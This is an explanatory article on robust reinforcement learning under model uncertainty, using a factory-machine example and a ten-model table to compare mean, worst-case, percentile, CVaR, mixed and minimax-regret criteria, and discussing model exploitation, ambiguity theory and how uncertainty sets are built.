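# Robust reinforcement learning under model uncertainty, and how to weigh average against tail outcomes when choosing a policy

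## What it means to choose a policy when the model is uncertain

Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose a policy, or rule for acting, when the model of the environment may be wrong. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent repeatedly takes an action, receives a numerical reward and finds itself in a new situation. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Trial and error in the real world is often slow, expensive or dangerous, so engineers let the agent practise in a model, which may be a hand-built simulator or a neural network fitted to past records. The model is never quite right, and a policy that does well in it can do badly in the real world. One remedy is to keep several plausible models and look for a policy that does well across them, which requires deciding how much average performance to give up for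 protection against the bad cases.

### States, actions and returns

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP by a set of states with one of them as the start, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

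Suppose a factory machine is either working or broken. Each morning the operator can run it gently, which earns 6 and never breaks it, or run it hard, which earns 10 but breaks it by evening with probability p. A broken machine never earns anything again. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on what the agent has observed. The two policies that matter here are always running the machine gently and always running it hard.

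The return G of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten days away counts about a third as much as the same reward today. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is a rough count of how many steps ahead still matter, and here it is 10.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

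V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is today's reward plus the discounted average value of the possible next states s′, under the action that makes this sum largest. Running the machine gently for ever is worth V = 6 + 0.9V, so V = 60. Running it hard for ever is worth V = 10 + 0.9(1 − p)V, so V = 10/(0.1 + 0.9p). In larger problems, a computer starts with every value at zero and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation, a procedure called value iteration. With p = 0.02, value iteration gives a working machine a value of 10, then 18.8, then 26.6, and converges to 84.7.

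All of this assumes that p is known. A complete model m specifies both transitions and rewards, and **J(π, m)** is the expected return of policy π in that model. Suppose the daily chance of a breakdown under hard running is 2% according to the maker's data sheet but 20% according to a neighbouring plant.

| J(π, m) | m₁: breaks on 2% of days | m₂: breaks on 20% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Run gently | 60 | 60 |
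| Run hard | 84.7 | 35.7 |

The ranking of the two policies reverses at a breakdown chance of about 7.4%. The operator cannot determine from m₁ alone which column describes the real machine.

### Why a policy exploits the model that produced it

An operator who trusts the data sheet when the neighbours are right expects 84.7 and gets 35.7. Searching for the best policy makes this kind of shortfall more likely, because the search favours policies whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose ten policies would each truly earn 60, and the model misjudges each one independently by an amount with a standard deviation of 10. The policy that looks best will appear to earn about 75 on average. With a thousand such policies, it will appear to earn about 92, although it would still earn only 60.

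Researchers call this model exploitation. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes it as optimisation finding the regions where an imperfect model's predictions are too optimistic, and *RENEW* (2026) treats it as the central weakness of learning inside a learned model. The problem gets worse when the new policy visits states that are rare in the model's training data. Those data come from whatever policy was running when they were collected, and, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the new policy may query the model at states with few records.

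The best-known demonstration is in Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs, then trained a policy entirely inside the imitation. In one setting, the policy survived an average of 2086 time steps in the imitation but 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 survived by a player pressing buttons at random. It had learned to move in a way that kept the imitation monsters from ever firing. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation noisier, and so harder to exploit, average survival fell to 918 steps in the imitation and rose to 1092 in the real game.

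Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, found that the training figures gave no warning of the problem. He trained a policy inside a learned model of a ten-player battle game, in imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps, and tested it in the real game after every update. Real wins repeatedly rose to about 30 in 60, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During one collapse, reward inside the model correlated only weakly with real wins (0.23), while kills in the real game correlated strongly with them (0.84). The policy was drifting towards avoiding fights, for which the model predicted too much reward.

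On its own records, the model predicted the right rate of tower falls, the events that decide the game. But on games that the final policy played, it predicted 1.79 times as many as happened. This is a single-author report on one game, and the correlations describe one collapse in one run, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The same pattern appeared in the fireball game eight years earlier.

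Is exploitation avoidable with a good enough model? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise version of the question. Two models m and m′ are exploitable if some pair of policies changes order between them:

J(π, m) > J(π′, m) and J(π′, m′) > J(π, m′)

Running the machine hard and running it gently are an example of such a pair. The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists if the set of policies allows small changes to the action probabilities in every direction. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies identically and models in which every policy earns the same. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not rule out such pairs.

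Taken alone, the theorem proves less than it seems to, since a reversal worth a thousandth of a point counts as much as a disaster. The more useful result bounds the size of the reversal. Scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest gap between the two models' transition probabilities at any state and action (the total variation distance, which for the machine is 0.18). Then the models cannot disagree about any pair of policies by more than ε in both directions, provided that the effective horizon is no longer than

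H(ε, δ) = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

For an error of one percentage point (δ = 0.01), the formula limits the reversal to at most 0.83 when the effective horizon is 10 and to about 50 when it is 100. Returns cannot exceed 10 in the first case or 100 in the second, so the same error can cause a reversal of up to a twelfth of the maximum possible return at the shorter horizon and up to half of it at the longer one. These are upper bounds, and the reversal for a particular pair of models may be far smaller.

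Experiments with short horizons are consistent with this. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), a policy's returns in the learned model and the true environment were highly correlated for a simulated one-legged robot, as long as the imagined episodes stayed short. Episodes of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on swinging up a jointed pendulum, using a planner that looks a short way ahead and replans at every step. Each of these checks covers one task, so they are evidence that exploitation can be avoided, but not that it is rare. Short horizons also leave out later events, so a planner that looks five days ahead cannot account for a breakdown in the second month.

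### Two kinds of uncertainty

The operator of the machine doesn't know whether the breakdown chance is 2% or 20%, which is epistemic uncertainty. The operator also doesn't know whether the machine will break today, which is aleatoric uncertainty and would remain even if the operator knew the right percentage. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the usual introduction to the distinction. In work on MDPs, the two types are also called parametric and internal uncertainty, respectively (Rigter, 2022, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*).

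The border between chance and missing knowledge depends on the model. A coin toss is the standard example of pure chance, yet *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. Similarly, if the operator gets a vibration sensor, some of what looked like chance in the machine's behavior becomes missing knowledge.

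The amount of epistemic uncertainty can depend on how it is measured. *Position* (2025) notes that when only two candidate models remain and they completely contradict each other, uncertainty is at its highest if measured by disagreement, but near its lowest if measured by the number of surviving candidates. Disagreement matters more for choosing a policy because it is what affects the return.

Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined as the kind that more data removes, although textbooks often describe it that way. The construction in the proof applies almost unchanged to the machine. If every record comes from days of gentle running, a million more such days will leave the operator exactly as ignorant about hard running as before,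 while a few days of hard running would start to reduce that ignorance at once. In Kieto's battle game, for example, retraining the model on the policy's own games raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points, with the policy's training recipe held fixed.

### A return with two layers of chance

With both kinds of uncertainty, a policy's return depends on two random draws. The first selects a model m from the plausible ones and happens only once. The second produces an episode within m, with return G. J(π, m) is the average of G over episodes with m held fixed. A policy therefore has one J value for each plausible model, and the returns of individual episodes vary around that value.

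When the models carry probabilities, a standard identity called the law of total variance separates the layers. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, apply it to MDPs:

Var(G) = Varₘ[ J(π, m) ] + Eₘ[ Var(G | m) ]

The first term is epistemic and measures how much the expected return varies between models. The second is aleatoric and measures the variance due to chance within each model, averaged over the models. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) checks a similar split at its extremes, where the variance is all epistemic with no data and all aleatoric with unlimited data. The unlimited-data limit holds only under Young's proviso that the data cover the actions in question.

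Suppose the operator thinks 2% and 20% are equally likely. Running hard then has an expected return of 60.2, the average of 84.7 and 35.7. Its epistemic variance is about 601 and its aleatoric variance about 511, which together give a standard deviation of 33. Running gently has almost the same expected return, since it returns 60 in either model, but it has no variance.

The split matters because repetition reduces only the aleatoric part. If an operator has a hundred such machines, all of the same make, good and bad luck should even out across them, and the aleatoric variance of the average return per machine falls from 511 to about 5. The epistemic variance stays at 601 because all hundred machines share the same true breakdown rate, so the total standard deviation only drops from 33 to about 25. Rigter similarly concludes that methods that guard against the worst model while averaging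 over luck within it suit a policy that will run many times. In a single run, such as one patient's course of treatment, the luck within the model does not average out.

### Where the subject comes from

Several fields reached this problem separately. Control engineers had long designed controllers that coped with random disturbances, but these controllers could still fail when the equations describing the system were wrong. Concerted work on this problem, called robust control, began in the 1980s, according to the review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In H-infinity control, the best-known branch of robust control, engineers choose the controller least sensitive to the worst possible disturbance, which amounts to playing a game against an opponent who picks the disturbance.

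Operations researchers asked how Bellman's equation changes when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, gave answers that became the foundation of robust MDPs. Suilen and colleagues trace related earlier work to formal methods, the mathematics of proving that systems behave as specified, where researchers had already replaced exact probabilities with intervals.

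Bayesian reinforcement learning instead puts a probability on every model and updates it as evidence comes in. In the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Valdettaro and Faisal credit to Duff (2002), the current belief becomes part of the state, so the best policy balances the information an action would provide against the reward it would bring. Robert Lucas described a version of the problem in economics in 1976, when he warned that policies derived from an estimated model can fail once people adapt to them.

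These traditions began separately and still disagree about whether to assign weights to the possible models. Robust control and robust MDPs use a set of models without weights, on the view that nobody can honestly supply them. The Bayesian tradition holds that deciding without weights throws information away.

The steps come in much the same order in both traditions. The operator first chooses a criterion, because the two policies tie on average but differ by 24 points if the neighbours are right. The operator then decides which models to consider, for example, whether to include 40% as well as 2% and 20%. The next step is to plan or train a policy against those models, which takes a line of algebra in this example and a great deal of simulation for a walking robot. The operator must estimate rare, very large losses separately, because ordinary test runs seldom contain any. After that, the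 operator can compare the finished policies and choose one to run.

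## Choosing what to maximise: average, worst case, tail average or regret

The machine operator's two policies tie on average, so choosing between them takes another rule, and two rules that both sound cautious disagree. If the operator looks only at the worse of the two models, running gently wins by 60 to 35.7. If the operator instead minimises the largest regret, running hard wins narrowly. Regret is the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy for the true model would have earned. The largest regret is 24.3 for running hard, if the neighbours are right, and 24.7 for running gently, if the data sheet is right.

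Two models are too few to distinguish all the rules in use, so the example below uses three policies and ten equally likely models. Each entry is an expected return J(π, m).

| Policy | Models 1–8 | Model 9 | Model 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | −200 |
| B | 75 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 35 | 35 | 35 |

### The criteria and what they choose

Write wₘ for the weight of model m, which is 0.1 for each model here. The most familiar criterion is the mean over models:

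E[J] = Σ wₘ J(π, m)

The means are 70 for A, 68 for B and 35 for C, so A ranks first by a small margin. For some fat-tailed losses the mean is infinite or undefined, and then it cannot rank the policies.

The worst-case criterion, which goes by the name of the statistician Abraham Wald, needs no weights. It picks the policy with the highest value of

minₘ J(π, m)

A, B and C score −200, 20 and 35, so C wins. C's average return is 33 points lower than B's, in exchange for 15 more points in a single model. Rigter describes this as the main shortcoming of worst-case methods, which can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a very unlikely one.

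The percentile criterion sets aside a chosen share of the worst models and scores a policy by the worst of those that remain. For a tail fraction α, the score is the largest y that satisfies

Pr[ J(π, m) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − α

People in finance call this quantity value at risk. With α = 0.2, A scores 100, B scores 75 and C scores 35. A would still score highest if it lost two million under model 10 instead of 200, because outcomes beyond the cut-off don't affect the score. Once α falls below 0.1, the operator can no longer set any model aside, and the criterion becomes the worst case, as *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes for its most cautious setting. The choice then switches from A to C, and B is not chosen at any value of α.

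Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, note that the percentile criterion also ignores the mean, so it cannot distinguish between two policies that share a percentile but differ everywhere else. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Delage and Mannor showed in 2010 that finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves large cases efficiently.

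Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the average of everything in the tail. With α = 0.2, it averages the worst two of the ten models. A scores (−200 + 100)/2 = −50, B scores (20 + 60)/2 = 40 and C scores 35, so B wins. A more general formula also covers the case where the tail includes only part of a model's probability:

CVaR(π) = max over b of { b − E[ max(b − J, 0) ] / α }

For A, the best b is 100. The return falls 300 short of that with probability 0.1, so the average shortfall is 30 and the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 100 − 30/0.2 = −50. Unlike maximising the percentile, maximising CVaR changes the chosen policy gradually as α increases, from C below 0.16 to B between 0.16 and 0.92, and then to A above 0.92.

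CVaR also avoids some paradoxes that arise with the percentile criterion. Rigter lists four axioms, borrowed from finance, that a sensible measure of risk should satisfy. One is that the risk of two strategies combined should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. The percentile criterion breaks this axiom. Suppose two machines each have an independent 4% chance of losing 100. At α = 0.05, the criterion gives each machine alone a loss of zero. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, which is above 5%, so the criterion gives the pair a loss of 100.

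CVaR satisfies all four axioms. Another popular rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, breaks the axiom that a policy should never score worse than another if it does at least as well in every model. A policy that earns 0 in nine models and 100 in the tenth has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900. With a penalty of 0.1 times the variance, it scores −80, while a policy that earns 0 in all ten scores 0.

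A mixed objective keeps both the mean and the tail in view, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

(1 − λ) E[J] + λ CVaR(π)

With λ = 0.5, the scores are 10, 54 and 35, so B scores highest. A is 2 points higher than B on the mean but 90 points lower in the tail, so A beats B only if the weight on the mean exceeds 90/92, or about 0.98.

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one available in the same model, and picks the policy that minimises

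maxₘ [ max over π′ of J(π′, m) − J(π, m) ]

In model 10, the best available return is C's 35, so A has a regret of 235. B's largest regret is 40, in model 9, and C's is 65, in each of the first nine models, so B is again the best choice by this criterion. Rigter considers the criterion less conservative than the worst case because a policy can achieve low regret only by coming close to the best in every model, whereas C does well in only one. Running A on a random tenth of occasions and B on the rest lowers the largest regret from 40 to 37, but Lobo and colleagues point out that randomising like this may be unethical in medicine outside a trial.

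Regret depends awkwardly on which policies are available. Suppose we add a policy D that earns 100 in model 10 and −100 everywhere else. Nobody would run D, and its largest regret is 200. But adding it raises the best available return in model 10 from 35 to 100, so B's largest regret rises to 80 while C's stays at 65. Minimising the largest regret now means choosing C over B because D was added, even though D itself would not be chosen.

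Finally, an engineer may have a safety requirement to meet and want the best average that meets it:

maximise E[J] subject to Pr[ J(π, m) < c ] ≤ β

If failure means an expected return below zero and the cap β is 5%, the engineer chooses B, because A fails with probability 10%. Raising the cap to 10% makes A eligible again. If the engineer keeps the 5% cap but counts any expected return below 30 as failure, only C qualifies. The constraint has the same form as the one in the percentile criterion, and neither depends on how bad a failure is.

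| Criterion | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 68 | 35 | A |
| Worst case | −200 | 20 | 35 | C |
| Percentile, α = 0.2 | 100 | 75 | 35 | A |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | −50 | 40 | 35 | B |
| Mixed, equal weights | 10 | 54 | 35 | B |
| Largest regret | 235 | 40 | 65 | B |
| Mean, with at most a 5% chance of J < 0 | fails the cap | 68 | 35 | B |

All these scores use expected returns, so they protect against choosing a policy for the wrong model but not against bad luck under the right one. Applying the same formulas to the returns of single episodes can give very different answers. If the operator knows that the machine breaks on 2% of days, there is only one model, so the CVaR over models for running hard is just its expected return, 84.7. But in the worst 5% of episodes, the machine breaks within the first three days and the average return is about 17.

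### Two meanings of "soft-robust"

Researchers use the term "soft-robust" for two of these criteria. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, use it for the plain mean over a set of models, which they regard as softer than the worst case. Lobo and colleagues use it for the mixture of mean and CVaR. In the example, the plain mean selects A and the mixture selects B for almost any weight, so the shared name does not make results from the two lines of work comparable.

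The two groups also differ on whether the true model stays fixed. Derman and colleagues assume that the probabilities over models factor state by state, and then treat the mean return over models as the return in a single averaged model. This is correct if a new model is drawn at every step, but not if the machine has a constant breakdown rate. The average of the 2% and 20% breakdown rates is 11%, and running hard at 11% is worth 50.3, well below its true average of 60.2. A planner who averages the models first would therefore reject running hard by a margin of nearly 10 points.

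Keeping the model fixed also lets the policy learn about the model over time. In Lobo and colleagues' chemotherapy example, a patient's condition provides information about how that patient responds to the drug. A planner that assumes the response changes at random from one visit to the next cannot use this information.

Lobo and colleagues also prove a result about model exploitation. Suppose the operator updates a prior on the data and picks the policy with the highest mean return over the resulting distribution of models. On average, that policy earns exactly the predicted return, so the search no longer systematically overestimates it. If the operator also puts weight on the tail, the chosen policy earns, on average, at least as much as predicted.

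In a test on a small problem with five states, three actions and 100 recorded transitions, planning in the single estimated model consistently overestimated the policy's return. Planning in the averaged model reduced the overestimate slightly, and averaging the returns removed it.

The theorem assumes that the true model is drawn from the operator's prior. The experiment was designed to meet that condition, but a real operator cannot ensure it. The result weakens one common argument for pessimism. If the prior is sound, exploitation alone is not a reason to use a tail criterion, so the case for caution rests on doubts about the prior.

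### CVaR as a worst case over weights

CVaR has a second definition that expresses exactly this kind of doubt. Suppose an opponent can replace the weights wₘ with new weights qₘ, but cannot multiply any model's probability by more than 1/α. Then

CVaR(π) = min over q of Σ qₘ J(π, m), where 0 ≤ qₘ ≤ wₘ/α and Σ qₘ = 1

The opponent does best by giving the worst model as much probability as allowed, then the next worst, until the weights add up to one. An operator who trusts the weights less can set a smaller tail fraction α, which lets the opponent move more probability. With α = 1, the opponent can change nothing and the score is the mean. With α = 0.2, the opponent can raise each model's weight from 0.1 to at most 0.5, so it puts all the weight on the two worst models and the score is their average. With α = 0.1, it can put all the weight on a single model, and the score is the worst case.

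The mixed objective works in the same way, with a floor as well as a ceiling. Lobo and colleagues prove that it equals the worst case over all weights that satisfy

(1 − λ) wₘ ≤ qₘ ≤ (1 − λ + λ/α) wₘ

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the same bounds for general optimisation problems. In the example, an equal mixture lets the opponent set each model's probability between 0.05 and 0.3. For B, the opponent puts 0.3 on each of models 9 and 10 and 0.05 on each of the others, which gives 6 + 18 + 30 = 54, as before.

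This makes the threshold of 0.98 look less extreme. At that setting, the opponent can raise the probability of model 10 from 10% to only about 11%, yet that is enough to erase A's lead over B. An operator who prefers A is therefore claiming to know the probability of the bad model to within about one percentage point. Few engineers could justify that precision for a list of simulators they wrote themselves.

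Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extend the idea from models to single episodes. They show that the CVaR of an episode's total cost equals the expected cost against an opponent who can multiply the transition probabilities at each step, provided the product of the multipliers along any one episode is at most 1/α. With α = 0.05 the limit is 20, so the opponent can double the probability of a bad step four times in an episode but not five, unless the episode also includes steps the opponent made less likely. Without this limit, the opponent could make every step as bad as possible. Protecting against bad luck in a trusted model is therefore mathematically the same as protecting against a limited amount of error in that model.

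Under this equivalence, a model with zero probability stays at zero because multiplying its probability by 1/α changes nothing, so CVaR over ten models gives no protection against an eleventh that nobody listed.

### Errors that a whole fleet shares

As with the hundred machines, repetition averages out luck but not model error. Sharing a model error across machines can affect the tail far more than the variance. Suppose a company runs a thousand robots. In one case, each robot has an independent 1% chance of failing. In the other, there is a 1% chance that the model behind their shared policy is badly wrong and all thousand fail; otherwise, none do. The company loses ten robots on average in both cases.

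With independent failures, the number of robots lost has a standard deviation of about 3 and lies between 2 and 20 in 99.8% of cases. With a shared failure, the standard deviation is nearly 100, because the company loses either no robots or all 1,000. The average loss over the worst 1% of cases is about 19 robots with independent failures and 1,000 with a shared failure.

The percentile criterion gets this comparison badly wrong. At α = 0.05, it scores the first fleet at 15 failures and the second at none, so it ranks the second fleet higher even though that entire fleet can be lost at once.

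Real fleets lie somewhere in between. A worn bearing affects one robot, while a vision system that misreads wet floors affects every robot on the first rainy day. If the company starts with ten robots and a shared fault appears promptly, it loses only those ten and learns what would have happened to the rest. A pilot of ten robots reveals much less about independent 1% failures, since about nine in ten such pilots would have none.

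### Putting the caution into the loss function

An expected-utility theorist would say that none of this requires a new criterion. Under expected-utility theory, each outcome gets a number for how good or bad it is, and the best choice is the one with the highest probability-weighted average. If losing a thousand robots at once is more than a hundred times as bad as losing ten, the company's loss function should reflect that. For example, if the loss is the square of the number of failures, the expected loss is about 110 for independent failures and 10,000 for the shared one, so the average distinguishes the two fleets without a tail criterion.

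The same approach works for the three policies. If the operator thinks a return of −200 is bad enough to be scored below −220, B has a higher mean than A. On this view, someone who is uneasy about A despite computing a mean of 70 has scored the outcomes incorrectly, and the remedy is to correct the scores.

This is a strong argument, but the correction is difficult in practice. Rigter notes that early work on risk in MDPs transformed costs this way, with an exponential function, and that it is hard to choose a transformation that produces the desired behaviour. Reward functions are difficult to design even without this task. Adding large penalties can also lead to irrational behaviour, and it obscures what the policy is optimising, especially when the original reward had a clear meaning such as money or distance.

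Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards robot by robot, but the expected total is then the same for both fleets, because each robot fails with probability 1% in both. A loss that distinguishes the fleets has to depend on the total number of failures, so the company must plan for the whole fleet at once. This makes the calculation harder but doesn't refute the theory, because a well-chosen loss function can express any attitude to the size of a disaster, provided the operator can supply the probabilities.

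### Deciding without a single prior

The dispute over whether anyone can always supply those probabilities is much older. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution, or prior. One axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two options give the same result in some event, changing that result for both should not affect which option a person prefers.

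In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem reasonable but break this principle. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use a version with an urn of 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow in unknown proportions. A person may prefer a prize of 10 for drawing black to the same prize for drawing red, yet prefer the prize for drawing red or yellow to the prize for drawing black or yellow. The second pair of bets only adds a prize for yellow to each bet in the first pair, so no single estimate of the number of red balls can justify both preferences.

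In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a rule that does justify them. The person keeps a set 𝒫 of priors and scores each option by its lowest expected utility:

V(f) = min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ u(f) ]

Here f is an option and u(f) is the utility of its outcome. If the number of red balls could be anything from 0 to 80, the bet on black scores 3.3 and the bet on red scores 0, while "red or yellow" scores 6.7 and "black or yellow" scores 3.3. The worst case over models and CVaR both follow the same rule. For CVaR, the set of priors is the opponent's permitted weights. Objections to the rule therefore apply to both criteria.

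Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objections concern decisions with more than one step. Suppose the player can pay a fee to add the prize for yellow, then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red. With a fee of 3, the best plan is to pay and then bet on red, which scores 3.7. With a fee of 4, the best plan is to skip the fee and bet on black, which scores 3.3. When the player chooses between black and red, the two situations differ only in money already spent, so a player who sticks to the plan bases the bet on a sunk cost.

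The player could instead decide afresh after hearing that the ball isn't yellow. The lowest possible probability is then one third for black and zero for red, so the player who had planned to bet on red switches to black. The player has then paid a fee for the "black or yellow" bet, which was available without the fee in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, and so is worse off whatever the colour of the ball. A player who foresees the switch might prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow, even though the information is free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that a rational person would find any of these outcomes embarrassing.

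In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) accept that the worst-case rule violates the sure-thing principle and that the principle is very attractive, but argue that obeying it can also be irrational. In their example, a health official must decide whether to give newborn babies a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, at unknown rates. To obey the axioms, the official would have to invent a probability and act as though it were known, and could hardly defend that to bereaved parents.

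They add that consistency is a low bar, since a person who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy every axiom and ignore all the evidence. When the evidence does not support a single prior, they think it is reasonable either to keep to a default choice or to judge the options by their worst cases, though they do not claim that either is perfectly rational.

The ten-model example shows how arbitrary a prior can be, because the effect of equal weights depends on how the engineer divides up the list of models. If the engineer had written three variants of model 10 instead of one, there would be twelve equally weighted models, with means of 25 for A, 60 for B and 35 for C, and B would win instead of A. Gilboa and colleagues make the same complaint about assigning equal probabilities in general. This kind of splitting doesn't affect the worst case, but adding a single far-fetched model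 can change which policy has the best worst case.

In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that the Bayesian approach does not explain what makes a belief reasonable, but they still think the worst-case rule is the wrong remedy. Their earlier paper instead attributes Ellsberg's choices to habit. People have learned to distrust bets when the other side can manipulate the odds, and they do the same in experiments where nobody can. On this account, caution is sensible only against an opponent. Policy search falls in between, because nobody is manipulating the model, but the search favours policies whose performance the model overestimates.

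Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position between the two camps. He agrees that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but he defends robustness as a separate aim from avoiding ambiguity. He also argues that robust choices can legitimately depend on context, even when this breaks the usual rules of consistency. If he is right, a rule that changes its ranking of B and C when D is added is not necessarily defective.

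How much the inconsistency argument matters to an operator depends on whether the operator replans after deployment. A policy fixed in advance cannot switch halfway, so it avoids the switch that left the player worse off, though it may still depend on sunk costs. An operator who replans faces the full problem. Tail criteria applied over many steps raise the same problem.

Sometimes the operator can choose a policy without settling on an exact prior. If the first nine models remain equally likely and only the probability of model 10 varies, B has the highest mean whenever that probability is between about 11% and 72%. An operator who can say only that it is between 15% and 50% does not have a prior in Savage's sense, but can still choose B.

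## Building the set of plausible models

No criterion makes up for a model that the list leaves out. If the operator deletes the tenth model from the table, A is best by mean, worst case, tail average and regret, because it earns 100 in each of the nine remaining models and beats B and C in all of them. But if the tenth model is the true one, A still returns −200.

Engineers usually build the set of plausible models from a simulator with uncertain physical settings, counts of outcomes in past records, or several neural networks fitted to the same records.

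### Ranges and priors on physical parameters

An engineer with a simulator can treat its uncertain settings, such as friction, mass or wind speed, as parameters. Each combination of values gives one complete model. A range for each parameter gives an uncertainty set, and a probability distribution over the parameters gives a weighted ensemble. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) includes a drone example in which the parameters describe the weather. In light wind the drone can safely take the short route to its target, but in strong wind a detour through a less cluttered area is safer. The engineer can also simulate wind stronger than any in the flight logs.

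Choosing how wide to make the ranges is difficult. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, warn that a wide set can make a policy so cautious that it performs poorly in every environment, while a narrow one can exclude the environment the robot will face. Having many parameters makes both problems worse. If each of ten independent ranges has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. Widening each range to 99.5% coverage raises that chance to about 95%, but the set then includes models with all ten parameters at their extremes, a combination that may be physically impossible.

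A prior can give extreme models less weight than the others, but even a prior that looks neutral can determine which policy is chosen, as equal weights on a list of models can. Suppose the operator knows only that hard running breaks the machine on between 2% and 20% of days. If the operator spreads probability evenly over that range, running hard has an expected return of 53.3, so the operator runs gently and earns 60. The same range can be expressed as an average lifetime of between 5 and 50 days under hard running. Spreading probability evenly over those lifetimes raises the expected return of running hard to 71.2, so the operator runs hard instead.

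Data from the real environment can narrow the ranges, though not equally for all parameters. In one of Xie and colleagues' tasks, a robot must insert a peg into one of two boxes, and the nearer box accepts only small pegs. The robot can learn from a few movements how strongly its arm responds to commands, but not how big the peg is. Xie and colleagues train several networks to predict the parameters from the robot's recent experience, then use the mean of the predictions as the centre of a new set and their standard deviation as its width. Ideally, the set shrinks for the arm's response and stays wide for the peg, so the policy remains cautious only about what it hasn't learned. They report that this gives better worst-case performance in new environments than earlier methods that relied on identification or robustness alone. The width is reliable only if the disagreement between the networks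 reflects how uncertain the parameters are.

### Confidence regions around estimated probabilities

When the engineer can list the states, they can estimate each transition probability from past records. The uncertainty set then contains every model whose probabilities are close enough to those estimates. For example, if the machine broke on two of 100 recorded days of hard running, the estimated breakdown chance is 2%, but the true chance could be higher.

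A common measure of closeness is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two distributions over all possible next states. With S next states, n records and a permitted error probability δ, the true distribution lies within the following distance of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ:

radius = √( 2 ln((2^S − 2)/δ) / n )

The formula for the radius r comes from bounding the error in the estimated probability of each group of next states. The L1 distance between the estimated and true distributions is twice the largest amount by which the estimate understates any group's probability. There are 2^S groups, but the empty and full groups always have probabilities 0 and 1, so only 2^S − 2 can be wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate understates the probability of any given group by more than r/2 with probability at most exp(−nr²/2). Adding these bounds,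 setting the total equal to δ and solving gives r.

With S = 2 and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 0.27 at n = 100 and a tenth of that at n = 10,000. An error in the breakdown chance counts twice in the L1 distance, once for "broken" and once for "working", so a radius of 0.27 allows an error of nearly 14 percentage points. The operator's estimate is 2%, so the set runs from 0 to 15.6%. Running hard is worth 41.6 at the top of that range, so an operator who plans for the worst case runs gently. If the estimate stayed at 2%, the operator would need 631 days of records to bring the top of the range below 7.4%, where the ranking of the two policies reverses.

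More data is needed when there are more possible next states. With 20, a radius of 0.27 requires about 457 records for each state and action instead of 100. With eight or fewer records in that case, the radius exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance, so the set excludes nothing. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) uses a slightly larger radius, whose formula also divides δ among all the states and actions so that the guarantee covers the whole model at once.

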